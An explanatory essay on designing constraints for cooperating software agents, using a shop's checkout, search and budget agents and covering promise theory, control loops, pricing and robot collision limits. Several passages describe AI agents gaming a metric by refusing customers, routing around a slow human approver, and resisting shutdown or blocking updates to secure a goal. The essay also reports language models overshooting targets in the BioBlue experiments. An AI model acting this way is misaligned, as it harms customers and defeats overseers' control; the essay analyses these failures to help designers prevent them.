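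| Plan | Fast replies (5) | Delivery dates (3) | Discount checks (3) | Total weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switch both features off | Met | Broken | Broken | 5 |
| Keep both features | Broken | Met | Met | 6 |

Under strict priority, with speed first, the agent switches both features off, whereas under weights it keeps them and lets the checkout slow down. An owner who chose 5 only to show that speed mattered most would be surprised by this, and could raise the weight to 7, which is more than the other two combined. In general, when constraints are either met or broken, weights give the same result as strict priority if each weight exceeds the sum of all the lower ones, as with 4, 2 and 1.

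Strict priority can also go wrong. If 94.9% of replies are fast, the agent will give up both features to reach 95%. The owner can prevent this by making the penalty depend on the size of the shortfall, but then they have to decide how many late replies are worth one missing delivery date. It seems reasonable to use strict priority where the order is obvious, such as security before convenience, and weights where the owner would accept a trade.

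MDS applied strict priority to operators' requests and dropped those that no longer fit into the schedule. Barrett and colleagues planned to keep the dropped requests on a list so the software could retry them if it had spare time or power. The checkout agent could likewise switch delivery dates back on when the rush ends.

### Too loose and too tight

The checkout constraint has a loophole. Suppose 10,000 customers try to pay within five minutes, but the checkout can handle only 2,000 of them quickly. The agent admits 2,000, answers 1,950 of those within 200 ms, and shows the other 8,000 a page asking them to come back tomorrow. If the timer counts only admitted customers, the agent scores 97.5% and meets the constraint, even though it turned away 80% of customers.

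An agent could do this without malice. Engineers often limit the number of customers to protect an overloaded system, so the agent could easily regard it as a normal solution. The main sign that a constraint is too loose is that the measured quantity looks excellent while something related gets worse. Here, response times stay good while completed orders fall. Another sign is that the checkout uses surprisingly few servers during the busiest hour.

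The owner can close the loophole by counting every attempt to pay and treating a refusal as a late reply. The agent would then score 19.5%. The owner could also require the agent to let in every customer whenever fewer than 25 servers are running. The agent could still meet the 95% limit by always neglecting the same 5%, perhaps customers with very large baskets. A separate limit for large baskets would prevent that. Before the sale, the owner can look for such gaps by asking another agent for the laziest plan that satisfies every rule.

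A constraint can also be so tight that it leaves only one choice and becomes a command. Suppose the owner lowers the limit from 200 ms to 100 ms, and the checkout can reach that speed during the sale only with all 25 servers. Then 25 is the only number in the range of 3 to 25 that meets the limit.

A constraint may be so tight that it amounts to a command if the agent makes the same choice whatever the circumstances, stays at the edge of its permitted range, and breaches the constraint after any small fault. The agent may also repeatedly ask for exceptions. One way to check is to ask for two substantially different plans that would both work. If there is only one, the owner can relax the constraint, or keep it if they want that one action and are willing to command it.

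### Formal rules and ordinary language

Writing a constraint as a formula is useful even when an agent built on a language model can read it in plain English, because the English can be ambiguous. In the checkout sentence, "every five-minute window" could mean 60 separate windows, one after another, or any stretch of five minutes.

Suppose 1,000 requests arrive every minute, and the only slow replies are 240 in the last minute of one five-minute window and 240 in the first minute of the next. Each window has 4.8% slow replies and passes, but a five-minute stretch that includes both of these minutes has 9.6% and fails. To write the rule as a formula, the owner has to choose whether it applies to separate windows or to every five-minute stretch.

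Programs can check formal rules automatically, and a model checker can search for violations before anyone runs the system. In Talcott's patrol example, one rule is that a robot at the eastern edge eventually reaches the western edge. If the rule doesn't hold, the model checker returns a counterexample, such as a run in which the robot runs out of energy on the way. The result applies to a simplified model, though, and may not hold if the real robot behaves differently. Formal methods also restrict what engineers can write. The conversion method in the thesis works only for goal networks whose time points occur in a fixed order.

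Ordinary language can express things that are hard to put into a formula, such as "be considerate to customers whose payment fails". It can also explain the purpose of a rule, as a commander's intent explains the purpose of an order.

Language models can translate ordinary sentences into formal rules, but they make mistakes. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025), by Wang, Sundarsingh and colleagues, builds a temporal-logic formula step by step by asking a language model questions. It estimates how uncertain each answer is and asks for help when the uncertainty is too high, so that users can set the success rate they want. In *AgentSpec* (2025), Wang, Poskitt and Sun had OpenAI's o1 model write safety rules for agents that control robots. About 96% of the actions the rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 71% of all hazardous actions. Newer models may do better, but missing rules are worrying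 because nobody notices them until something goes wrong.

A translation can also be a valid formula with the wrong meaning. For example, the instruction "don't start extra servers until the payments agent approves" could be translated using either of temporal logic's two versions of "until". The strong version requires that the approval eventually comes, while the weak version only forbids starting the servers before it does. If the payments agent never approves and the checkout agent keeps waiting, the checkout agent violates the strong version but not the weak one. The owner almost certainly meant the weak version.

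Owners who can't read formulas can check them by looking at examples. A program can generate short histories, and the owner can say which ones should be allowed. For instance, if only ten customers reach the checkout between 22:50 and 22:55 and one waits 250 ms, 90% of the replies are fast, which breaks the 95% rule. Most owners wouldn't care about one slightly slow reply, and could add that the rule applies only to windows with at least 100 requests.

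It makes sense to keep both versions. The agent reads the sentence and its purpose, and a separate program uses the formula to check the agent's work, because an agent may break even a perfectly clear rule. The owner should also name one version as binding, because the two will sometimes differ. For example, someone may change the limit from 200 ms to 300 ms in the sentence and forget to change the formula.

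## How an agent meets a constraint without being given orders

If the owner posts a constraint and no coordinator turns it into orders, each agent has to work out its own actions. It can do this by repeating four steps:

1. Observe the actual state. The search service has three servers running.
2. Compare it with the required state, which is five.
3. Act to reduce the difference, here by starting two servers.
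4. Wait a little, then go back to the first step.

This cycle is a *reconciliation loop*. A thermostat runs one, and so do the controllers in the Mission Data System.

### CFEngine and Kubernetes

Mark Burgess, a computer scientist in Oslo, created CFEngine in 1993 to manage large numbers of computers. Each computer runs its own copy, which reads a list of required states and repairs whatever differs from it. Burgess's Linux Journal article *Promise Theory* gives the example of the file that lists a computer's users. The file must belong to the administrator, and everyone else may read it but not change it. If someone loosens these permissions, CFEngine restores them the next time it runs. It keeps doing this until someone replaces the required state, whereas a command ends once the computer has carried it out.

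Kubernetes, which Google released in 2014, does the same for whole services. The owner of a search service records that five copies of it should be running. A program called a controller keeps comparing this number with the number of copies that exist, and starts or stops copies if the two differ. If the store that holds the record goes offline, the copies already running keep running.

Suppose the search service has three servers and needs five. The owner's office sends the search agent a message but gets no confirmation. The office can't tell whether the message or the confirmation was lost, so it sends the message again, and both copies arrive.

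| What happens | Servers after "start two more" | Servers after "keep five running" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the message | 3 | 3 |
| The message arrives | 5 | 5 |
| The message arrives again | 7 | 5 |
| One server crashes | 6 | 4, then 5 after the next pass of the loop |

The office could avoid the extra servers by never resending a command, but then a lost message would leave the service with three servers. Even if the command arrived exactly once, the crash would leave four until someone noticed and ordered another.

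### Repeatable actions and states

The second message is safe because repeating it has no further effect. Engineers call such an operation *idempotent*. Burgess (2026), in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, describes CFEngine's version mathematically. Let *q* be any state the computer may be in, *q\** the required state, and π the repair. Then:

> π(*q*) = *q\** and π(*q\**) = *q\**

The first equation means that the repair brings the computer to the required state from any starting state. The second means that the repair doesn't change a computer already in that state, so *q\** is a *fixed point*. An agent can therefore run the repair at any time without first checking whether it has already done so.

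Steps in a loop are not automatically safe to repeat. If the search agent orders two servers and checks again before they appear in the count, it will order two more. To prevent this, the agent can ask for servers with fixed names, "search-4" and "search-5", to exist. A second request for "search-4" then does nothing if that server is already starting. Similarly, repeating "charge the customer $40" could charge the customer twice. The shop can avoid this by requiring that "order 5512 has exactly one payment of $40", as long as the payment system checks the order number before it charges.

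A loop also differs from a rule such as "when a server crashes, start another". That rule responds to an event, so if the agent never receives the crash signal, it never replaces the server. Remote Agent froze on Deep Space 1 because one of its threads was waiting for a signal that never came. A loop that reads the current state can miss any number of signals and still find the shortage on its next pass. In his slides *An Introduction to Promise Theory*, Burgess (2006) dismissed event-based rules as "triggered fire-fighting" and argued that timing should matter less in a system that returns to a stable state.

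Events still help the agent respond quickly. A crash notification can trigger the loop immediately, while a check every minute catches any crash the agent wasn't notified about. Neither method can undo what happened before the agent responded. If the file of users was open to changes for five minutes, restoring its permissions doesn't remove an account that an intruder added.

### Promise theory

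A loop can only correct what its agent controls. The checkout agent can keep its own servers running, but it needs the stock agent to report whether an item is available. Burgess developed *promise theory* to describe this kind of cooperation, at first between copies of CFEngine.

In promise theory, a promise is an agent's declaration of how it intends to behave. *Quantitative Promise Theory* (Burgess, 2026) treats it as a constraint on the agent's own behaviour, not a guarantee or an obligation. A promise requires no feelings or conscience. The book *Promise Theory* (Bergstra and Burgess, 2019) counts the coloured bands on a resistor as a promise of 500 ohms to within 5%.

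The main rule is that an agent can promise only its own behaviour. The checkout agent can't promise customers that the stock agent will answer, only that it will show availability if the stock agent does. This conditional promise gives customers little assurance until the stock agent promises to answer.

An offer also has no effect until the other agent accepts it. If S is the sender, R the receiver, and *b* the content of a promise, Burgess writes the pair as:

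> S → R: +*b*<sub>S</sub> (S promises to give)
>
> R → S: −*b*<sub>R</sub> (R promises to accept)

Only the overlap between what one agent offers and what the other accepts, *b*<sub>S</sub> ∩ *b*<sub>R</sub>, passes between them. If the stock agent offers up to 200 answers a second and the checkout agent accepts up to 150, the overlap is up to 150 a second. If the checkout agent never reads the answers, the overlap is empty, however well the stock agent does its job.

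A command is an *imposition*, an attempt to get another agent's cooperation without its prior consent. Burgess compares it to throwing a ball to someone without arranging it first. The catcher may not be looking, have full hands, or not want the ball. Commands work reliably only on agents that have promised to obey them. A server starts when the search agent tells it to because someone configured it to accept the instruction from that agent. Central command is a special case in which ten agents have each promised to follow one coordinator.

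### The case against obligations

Bergstra and Burgess argue that designers should avoid building systems on obligations, meaning requirements one party places on another, if promises could work instead. One reason is that an agent making a promise knows its own circumstances, which is the kind of local knowledge Hayek emphasised.

Orders can also conflict. Suppose finance tells the search agent to run at most eight servers, and sales, unaware of this, tells it to run at least ten. The agent can't obey both orders, and it can't resolve the conflict without talking to both departments. If the departments had to ask for promises instead, the agent could promise finance that it would run at most eight servers and then refuse sales. Sales would learn before the evening rush that it wasn't going to get ten.

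Promises also help with diagnosis. In Farrow's interview *promises, promises* (2007), Burgess says that without a promise, you can't tell whether a component won't cooperate or can't. If the stock agent never promised to answer within 50 milliseconds, a slow answer is a mistake in the design. If it did promise, the slow answer is a fault in the agent or in something it depends on, and the engineers should look there.

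These are good reasons to ask agents what they can do before relying on them, but weaker reasons to give up obligations. An agent that receives conflicting orders could report the conflict too, and refusing sales doesn't produce any servers. Consistent promises can also add up to the wrong result. If all ten agents each promise to spend at most $200 an hour and keep their word, together they may still spend $2,000 an hour. The Linux Journal article accepts that the main challenge is to see how the desired result emerges from the separate promises.

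Promises can also be numerous. Burgess notes that agents with minimal trust in one another would each have to promise every other agent to play its part. The shop's ten agents would need 90 promises, plus 90 more to accept them. If each agent instead promises to follow the limits the owner posts, ten promises are enough. This arrangement looks much like an obligation the agents have agreed to, and it may be the most practical one.

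### When a promise is missing or broken

Promise theory places the responsibility for a broken promise mostly on the agent that relied on it. Burgess's *Downstream Principle* holds that the receiver makes the final decision about what it accepts, so it should plan for failure and arrange other suppliers. If one card processor stops responding, the checkout should switch to a second. In Farrow's interview, Burgess suggested another response, which is to stop carrying a network's traffic if it stops carrying yours.

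The receiver can also check more often. Burgess derives a checking rate by analogy with kinetic energy. The rate rises with the square root of the shortfall in trust, so the receiver checks twice as often when the shortfall is four times as large. The units of trust are arbitrary, so the formula can't give a number of checks per hour, but it seems sensible to watch unreliable suppliers more closely.

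All of this works best when an agent can turn to another supplier. The shop has only one stock agent, and Burgess concedes that an agent with no alternative has in effect given up its independence. The checkout agent can still prepare a poorer service that doesn't need the stock agent, such as taking orders and confirming availability by email. But if the stock agent never promises to answer, somebody with authority over it has to reprogram or replace it. The Linux Journal article calls getting components to make the right promises "a separate problem", but it is a large part of the problem the shop's owner faces.

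Meeting a constraint without being given orders is harder for language models. Burgess describes a prompt as something like a vague bound on what to expect, because the same words don't produce a precisely predictable response. A language-model agent prompted to "keep five servers running" therefore makes a much weaker promise than CFEngine does when it loads the same rule.

*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) divides an AI agent into a language model, a set of tools, and a program that connects them. The connecting program sends the model a description of the situation and the desired outcome, and the model returns text and suggested uses of tools. The program determines whether to act on each suggestion, each tool accepts or rejects the request, and the results go back to the model for another round. Since the model's output is only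 a recommendation, the owner doesn't depend on the model's promise alone. If the customer database rejects every request to delete a record, the agent can't delete one through it even if the model recommends doing so.

The paper uses the same reasoning to trace responsibility for harm. It assigns the owner "ultimate responsibility" for an agent, but also gives the end user the final responsibility for choosing to use the service. That may be accurate about who could have acted differently, but it is a poor guide to blame, because a customer at the checkout can't see the agents behind it or judge them.

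Looking for another supplier can also be dangerous when the missing promise is a person's approval. In the shop, a person reviews the messages agent's replies to complaints. Burgess warns that an agent may decide that a slow human reviewer has broken a promise to respond, and go elsewhere for its next step. The owner should therefore specify which promises have no substitute, so that the agent waits or stops if they fail. Burgess also accepts imposed limits for AI agents. In the same paper, he calls policy imposed by people on machines "the natural choice" and recommends building a programmed death into agent systems.

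### How loops fail

A loop can do harm when its information is out of date. Suppose the search agent checks every minute and corrects the whole difference at once, but the count it reads is a minute old. For simplicity, assume servers start and stop immediately. The last column shows the same service with two remedies, explained below the table.

| Minute | Servers running | Count the agent reads | Action | Servers running with both remedies |
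| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | Start 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | Start 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | None | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | Stop 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 7 | Stop 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | None | 5 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | Start 2 | 5 |

At minute 1, the agent has five servers but still reads three, so it starts two more. The old reading has the same effect as a repeated command. The number then keeps swinging between three and seven, repeating every six minutes. With readings two minutes old, the swings would grow, reaching nine servers at minute 3 and none at minute 7.

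The owner could easily miss this cycle. The average over each cycle is exactly five servers, so the hourly bill looks right. A report that samples the service every six minutes, starting at minute 1, would show five servers every time. To see the cycle, the owner has to sample more than twice per cycle, which here means more often than every three minutes. The owner would notice the problem sooner in a log of the agent's actions, since a steady service shouldn't start and stop dozens of servers an hour.

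One remedy is a *rate limit*, which restricts how much the agent can change in a given time. If it can start or stop only one server a minute, the number of servers swings only between four and six. Another is a *dead band*, a range around the target in which the agent does nothing. Ignoring differences of one server has no effect by itself in this example, because the readings are always either correct or off by two. With both remedies, the service reaches five servers at minute 2 and stays there.

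With the dead band, the agent doesn't replace a server if one of the five crashes, because it ignores a count of four. The owner could let the agent ignore one extra server but never a missing one, but the service would then settle at six servers, which costs an extra $10 an hour. In this example, it would be simpler to have the agent wait two minutes after each change, until the count includes its effect. Kubernetes uses similar remedies when it adjusts a service to its load. By default, it ignores deviations of up to 10%, and it removes copies only if every calculation in the past five minutes allowed it.

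Two loops can also work against each other. Suppose the search agent keeps at least ten servers running for speed, while a cost-saving program cuts every service to eight. Each minute, one starts two servers and the other stops two. Testing them separately doesn't reveal the problem, because each works as intended, but the log shows them reversing each other's changes. The usual remedy is to let only one program control each quantity. The search agent alone would set the number of servers, and the cost-saving program could only change the limit that the search agent has to respect. This doesn't help if the loops control different quantities that affect each other, such as the number of results on a page and the number of servers. In that case, making one loop react much more slowly than the other can help.

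A loop may also overreact to a bad reading. If the monitoring system fails and reports no searches, the search agent may shut down nearly all its servers in the middle of the sale. A rate limit gives people time to notice. The agent should also treat a missing or implausible reading as unknown and change nothing, at least until it can check a second source.

### Whether a bounded goal restrains an agent

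An agent told to keep five servers running seems to have no reason to take more, while one told to answer as many searches as possible always does. Some writers on AI safety doubt that limited goals are so safe. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that an AI asked to make a million paperclips might never stop working, because it could never be completely certain that it had made a million, and more counting and checking would always make it a little surer.

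The same could happen to a search agent whose only goal is to keep searches under one second. Suppose the chance of missing this limit in a given hour is one half with one spare server, and each further spare halves it. With *k* spares, the chance is 2<sup>−*k*</sup>. Ten spares bring it down to about 0.1%, and twenty to about one in a million. It never reaches zero, so an agent that tries to minimize it will always have a reason to add another server, even though the goal itself is limited.

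The owner can limit how many spare servers the agent adds by having it count their cost. If a slow hour costs the shop $1,000 and a server costs $10 an hour, the sixth spare is worth having because it saves $15.63 an hour on average. The seventh saves only $7.81, so the agent should stop at six. This works only for costs the owner has included. The agent might also raise its chance of success by blocking other agents' software updates or keeping its own servers from being switched off, and the owner may not have priced those actions.

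The owner could instead let the agent stop once it is, say, 99% sure, which takes seven spares. This is close to Simon's satisficing. The agent no longer needs to do more, but it still can, since a plan with 70 spares also passes. An upper limit on servers would exclude that plan but leave the agent free to use other means, so the owner needs to limit the agent's actions as well as the result.

Roland Pihlakas takes a more favourable view of bounded goals. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta on their experiments, points to living things, which keep temperature or hunger within a range and suffer from too much as well as too little. Pihlakas argues that such goals lower the stakes of each objective and reduce the incentive for extreme behaviour. The argument seems right when bounded goals are compared with unlimited ones, but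 it assumes that the agent keeps pursuing the goal it received.

### Language models that overshot their targets

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested this assumption on two small language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one task, the model had to keep a quantity near a target of 100, with a tolerance band of 10. At each step, the model chose how much to add, and a random fluctuation then moved the quantity up or down. The model couldn't subtract, so when the level was too high, the model had to add nothing and wait. After each step, it saw the new level and a score that fell if the level was too far from the target in either direction. Each model had ten runs of 100 steps.

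Both models mostly succeeded with one quantity, but with two independent quantities, A and B, both sometimes pushed one of them far beyond its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini controlled both well for about 40 steps. It then kept adding to B, which was 37 above its target at step 51 and 227 above it at step 100. In another run, it added 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35 to B in successive steps and, with a few interruptions, kept increasing the amount it added until it reached 325. B ended up almost 11,000 above its target of 100. In the steps the paper prints from this run, A stayed within 10 of its target.

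The models had plenty of space left in their context windows, so they hadn't run out of memory. Pihlakas and colleagues report that once a model had gone wrong, it usually didn't recover. In a different task, where the models had to balance two quantities without upper limits, an explicit hint about balance helped but didn't prevent every failure.

This failure differs from the one Bostrom described. The models left the range by a huge margin and their scores fell, so they weren't making sure of staying in it. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations, including that the models copied the pattern of their own recent actions or that they fell back on maximising when uncertain, but did not test these against each other. The steady increase by five looks more like continuing a number sequence than pursuing a goal, which favours the first explanation.

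The experiment is weak evidence of how often such failures happen. The paper reports selected failures without an overall rate, and both models date from 2024, while current models complete much longer tasks. But the task was extremely easy, since a program that added the shortfall whenever the level was below 100, and otherwise added nothing, would never have pushed the level above the target.

The shop's owner can leave the simple arithmetic in a loop to ordinary code, which counts the servers, compares the number with the target, and starts or stops them. The language model can then handle questions such as which features to simplify during a rush. If the model has to choose a quantity, the code can reject any change above a fixed size. The code can also give the model only the target and the current reading on each pass, so that the model has no pattern of its own to copy. The models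 in BioBlue didn't need a record of their earlier actions to do the task.

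## Dividing a shared limit among agents

A loop works when an agent can measure the quantity it has to control. The search agent can count its own servers, but the $1,000 limit applies to the combined spending of all ten agents, and each agent sees only its own bill. If search and checkout add servers at the same moment, the shop may overspend without either agent being able to tell.

With *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>10</sub> for the agents' hourly spending, the limit is:

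> *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *x*<sub>10</sub> ≤ 1,000

The simplest way to divide it is to allow each agent $100. If every agent stays within its share, the total can't exceed $1,000, and the agents don't have to exchange any messages.

The drawback is waste. Suppose search and checkout each need $220 an hour during a sale, and the other eight services need $60 each. The total is $920, which the shop can afford. But search and checkout have to stop at $100 each, so together they fall $240 short, while the other eight leave $320 unused.

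The owner could fix unequal shares instead, with $220 for each of the two busy services and $70 for each of the rest. That suits this evening, but if a late delivery van fills the inbox the next morning and the messages agent needs $150, it will be short of money while search has plenty.

### Leases, trades and prices

Shares can also move while the agents work, for example through leases. A *lease* is a permission or share that lapses at a set time unless renewed. Suppose each agent has a permanent share of $50, and the other $500 sits in a pool from which agents can lease for ten minutes at a time. If search and checkout lease $170 each and the other eight lease $10 each, every service has what it needs and $80 stays in the pool.

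If the search agent crashes, its $170 returns to the pool within ten minutes, even if no one notices the crash. The pool should lend the money again only once the old servers have actually shut down, or the shop will pay for both sets. An owner can also stop an agent by refusing to renew its lease.

The length of the lease matters too. If agents renew after five minutes, they always have at least five minutes left, so the pool can go offline for that long without harm. A one-hour lease would survive a longer outage but could tie up a crashed agent's money for an hour. Leases also don't discourage hoarding. Search might lease $300 at five o'clock just in case, leaving too little in the pool for checkout at six.

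A second way is to let agents trade. Each starts with a $100 share, and six of the quiet agents each sell $40 of theirs, three to search and three to checkout. The buyer's share rises by as much as the seller's falls, so the total stays at $1,000. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) suggests a similar arrangement for many firms that make the same product, where the centre fixes the total and a market divides it. J. H. Dales had already proposed such a market for rights to pollute.

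The quiet agents need a reason to sell, such as credits they can spend when they are busy. The agents also need a shared record of who owns what. If the stock agent sold the same $40 to both search and checkout, the shares would add up to $1,040.

The third way is to charge more for servers when the agents want too many. The owner's office adds a surcharge to the $10 rent, and each agent keeps only the servers that are worth the higher price to its service. When the total need is $920, the surcharge is zero and every agent rents what it needs.

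Now suppose the rush grows until search and checkout need 30 servers each. The other eight agents still need six each, so the total is 108, which exceeds the limit of 100. The office raises the surcharge by 50 cents for each server over the limit, and the agents reply with new requests.

| | Surcharge per server | Search | Checkout | Recommendations | Other seven | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
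| Start | $0 | 30 | 30 | 6 | 42 | 108 |
| Round 1 | $4 | 26 | 30 | 4 | 42 | 102 |
| Round 2 | $5 | 25 | 30 | 3 | 42 | 100 |

Search gives up one server for each dollar of surcharge, because its last few servers make searches only slightly faster. Checkout keeps all 30, since each brings in far more than $15 an hour. The office doesn't need to know any of this, because the surcharge works like the price of tin in Hayek's example.

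The agents should settle the price before they rent anything. Otherwise the shop would spend $1,080 an hour before the first round and $1,020 after it.

Weitzman also warns that adjusting a price in small steps can take a very long time to reach the right level, and that large steps may never reach it. If the office raised the surcharge by $2 for each excess server, the surcharge would jump from zero to $16. Search would drop to 14 servers and recommendations to its minimum of one, for a total of 87. The office would then cut the surcharge back to zero, the total would return to 108, and the cycle would repeat.

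### The price as a multiplier

Mathematically, the surcharge is the *Lagrange multiplier* on the shared limit. Let *n<sub>i</sub>* be the number of servers agent *i* runs, and *v<sub>i</sub>*(*n<sub>i</sub>*) what they earn for the shop after paying their rent. The owner wants the largest total earnings from at most 100 servers. Instead of imposing the limit directly, the office can charge λ for each server above it:

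> *L* = Σ *v<sub>i</sub>*(*n<sub>i</sub>*) − λ(Σ *n<sub>i</sub>* − 100)

For any given λ, this splits into ten separate problems. Each agent chooses *n<sub>i</sub>* to maximise *v<sub>i</sub>*(*n<sub>i</sub>*) − λ*n<sub>i</sub>*, for which it needs only its own earnings and the current price. The office then updates the price, never letting it fall below zero:

> new λ = max(0, λ + 0.5 × (Σ *n<sub>i</sub>* − 100))

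The owner can also see from the final price what the limit costs the shop. Search keeps its 26th server at a surcharge of $4 and gives it up at $5, so one more server would earn the shop between $4 and $5 an hour after rent. Majone discussed this kind of gain from relaxing a constraint. If the owner can find another $10 an hour in the budget, it is worth spending on servers.

The method works best when each extra server is worth less than the one before. If a service needs either six servers or none, there may be no price at which the total comes to exactly 100.

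All three remedies need some central part, though none of these parts has to decide what the agents do with their servers.

| Method | Result when the total need is $920 | Central part | If that part fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal shares | $240 unmet, $320 unused | None, once the owner has set the shares | Nothing changes |
| Leases | All needs met, $80 left in the pool | A pool that records leases | Leases lapse, and each agent falls back to $50 |
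| Trading | All needs met after six trades | A shared record of who owns each share | Agents keep their current shares but can't trade |
| Price | All needs met, no surcharge | A program that adds up requests and posts the price | The old price stays, and spending can drift above the limit |

### When a price works better than a quantity

The last row shows a weakness of relying on a price. The office can set either a price or a total. If it knew exactly what every server was worth to the agents, both would lead to the same outcome. Weitzman (2018) explains in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* that without this knowledge, fixing either the price or the total leaves the other uncertain.

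Weitzman's 1974 formula estimates which is better:

> Δ ≈ σ²*B*″ / (2*C*″²) + σ² / (2*C*″)

Here Δ is the expected advantage of the price. In the shop, the agents supply savings by giving up servers. *C* is what the shop loses without those servers, a loss the agents know best, and *B* is what the owner gains from the smaller bill. *C*″ measures how quickly the loss per server rises as the agents give up more. *B*″ is negative and measures how quickly the owner's gain per server falls. The variance σ² measures how wrong the office may be about the loss per server.

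The price is better if *C*″ is larger than the size of *B*″, and the quantity is better if *C*″ is smaller. Suppose each further server the agents give up costs the shop $1 more than the last, so *C*″ = 1. Suppose also that the office's estimate is typically wrong by $3, so σ² = 9. With a price, a $3 error makes the agents give up three servers too many or too few.

If the owner doesn't much mind a slightly larger bill, *B*″ might be −0.5. Then Δ is $2.25 an hour, which favours setting a price. If the shop's bank blocks payments soon after spending passes $1,000, the first few servers above the limit matter a lot, and *B*″ might be −4. Then Δ is −$13.50 an hour, so the office should fix the quantity. Weitzman's example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to supply them would be inefficient, because some could do it more cheaply than others, but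 offering a price might bring too few planes.

The case for a price is stronger with many agents, because the office's errors about them partly cancel out. With ten identical agents and independent errors, the first term of the formula shrinks to a tenth of its size, and Δ in the second example rises from −$13.50 to +$2.70. The errors may not cancel out during a sale, when search, checkout and payments all get busy at once.

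The choice also matters less if the office can correct its mistakes quickly. Weitzman notes that the comparison loses its relevance if planners can adjust continually and producers respond at once. An office that updates the price every minute comes close to meeting these conditions, except at the start of a rush.

Some evidence counts against using prices inside an organisation. Weitzman pointed out that private firms almost never use them to allocate their own resources, and that Ford and General Motors had tried it and given it up. Software agents can respond to a new price faster than a car factory can, but a surcharge affects a language-model agent only if something makes it weigh the cost against the benefit. The owner can have ordinary code make that comparison.

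The shop can combine both methods. Weitzman notes in a 2018 paper that a price with upper and lower limits on the quantity does better than a price or a quantity limit alone. The office could post a surcharge and have a program refuse the 101st server.

### Limits that bind pairs

Other limits apply to pairs of agents. The payments and checkout agents, for instance, shouldn't restart their services in the same minute. In a group of moving robots, every pair has such a limit, because no two may collide.

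In *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems*, Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2017) let each robot follow its own plan until a collision is imminent. A controller then makes the smallest change to the robots' movements that keeps them a minimum distance apart. The robots control their acceleration, so the controller's constraints have to allow for braking. In *The Robotarium*, Pickem, Glotfelter and colleagues (2016) describe a simpler version for robots that set their speed directly, which they use in a laboratory where outside researchers run their own programs on real robots.

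Let *d* be the distance between two robots and *D* the minimum. Define:

> *h* = *d*² − *D*²

This number is positive while the robots are far enough apart and zero when they reach the minimum. The *barrier condition* limits how fast it may fall:

> d*h*/d*t* ≥ −γ*h*

The rate constant γ sets how fast the robots may approach. The maximum rate at which *h* may fall shrinks in proportion to *h*, so *h* never drops below its starting value times *e*<sup>−γ*t*</sup>, which is always positive.

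If the robots drive straight at each other at speeds *v*<sub>1</sub> and *v*<sub>2</sub>, the distance shrinks at *v*<sub>1</sub> + *v*<sub>2</sub>. By the chain rule, *h* then changes at −2*d*(*v*<sub>1</sub> + *v*<sub>2</sub>), and the condition becomes:

> 2*d*(*v*<sub>1</sub> + *v*<sub>2</sub>) ≤ γ(*d*² − *D*²)

Suppose the minimum distance is 1 m, the robots are 2 m apart, and γ is 1 per second. Then 4(*v*<sub>1</sub> + *v*<sub>2</sub>) ≤ 3, so their combined approach speed can be at most 0.75 m/s. If they split this equally, each may approach at up to 0.375 m/s. At 1.5 m apart, the limit falls to about 0.21 m/s each, and at 1 m it is zero. Sideways movement doesn't count toward the limit because it doesn't bring them closer.

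The guarantee comes from adding the two halves, so each robot depends on the other to keep to its half. If one approaches at 0.6 m/s while the other uses its full 0.375 m/s, the total is 0.975 m/s, which breaks the condition. The second robot would have to slow to 0.15 m/s, which requires knowing the first robot's speed. Both robots also need accurate measurements of the distance between them.

An equal split can waste speed, just as equal shares can waste money. If one robot approaches at only 0.1 m/s, a central controller could let the other go at 0.65 m/s, but an equal split limits it to 0.375 m/s. A parked crate needs no share, so a robot approaching one could use the full 0.75 m/s.

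Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, divide the limit between each pair of robots in proportion to how hard each can accelerate. They tested this on three small robots that could accelerate at 2 m/s² and a large one limited to 0.5 m/s². When a small robot is paired with the large one, the small robot's share is four-fifths. When the four had to swap places across a rectangle, the small ones turned aside and the large one kept going. The paper notes that robots can also keep a safe distance and still block one another's way, a form of deadlock.

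The main reason to accept some waste is that central calculation becomes slow. Pickem and colleagues found that a central computer needed 78 milliseconds per update for 100 robots, which form 4,950 pairs. That was too slow for the 30 updates a second they wanted. When each robot considered only its neighbours, its calculation took 5.4 milliseconds. They ran all these calculations on one computer and divided the total time by the number of robots, so the 5.4 milliseconds leaves out any delay from communication.

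### Choosing from a list of options

Speeds and budgets can change by small amounts, but many decisions are choices from a short list. Suppose each of the shop's agents must restart its service overnight in one of four time slots. Checkout and payments may not use the same slot. Search and recommendations can share a slot with a penalty of 5 points, because the remaining service has to answer without the other's data.

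This is a *distributed constraint optimisation problem*, or DCOP. *Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems and Applications* (Fioretto, Pontelli and Yeoh, 2016) defines a DCOP by its agents, variables that each belong to one agent, a finite list of possible values for each variable, and cost functions. A cost function gives the cost of each combination of values for the variables it covers, or marks the combination as forbidden. The agents look for a value for every variable so that the total cost is as low as possible and no combination is forbidden. Each agent usually knows only the cost functions that involve its own variables, and exchanges messages only with agents whose variables are in those same functions.

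The effort of finding the best plan can grow quickly as agents are added. Ten agents with four slots each have about a million possible plans, and twenty have about a trillion. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case.

In algorithms that guarantee the best plan, this growth can appear in the number of messages or in their size. In *synchronous branch and bound*, the agents extend a plan one after another and drop it once it costs more than the best complete plan so far. Each message is short, but the number of messages can grow exponentially with the number of agents. Another algorithm, DPOP, needs only about as many messages as there are agents, but the messages can be huge. The largest has about four entries, one for each slot, if the costs connect the agents in a chain, but up to 4<sup>9</sup>, or 262,144, if every agent shares a cost with every other.

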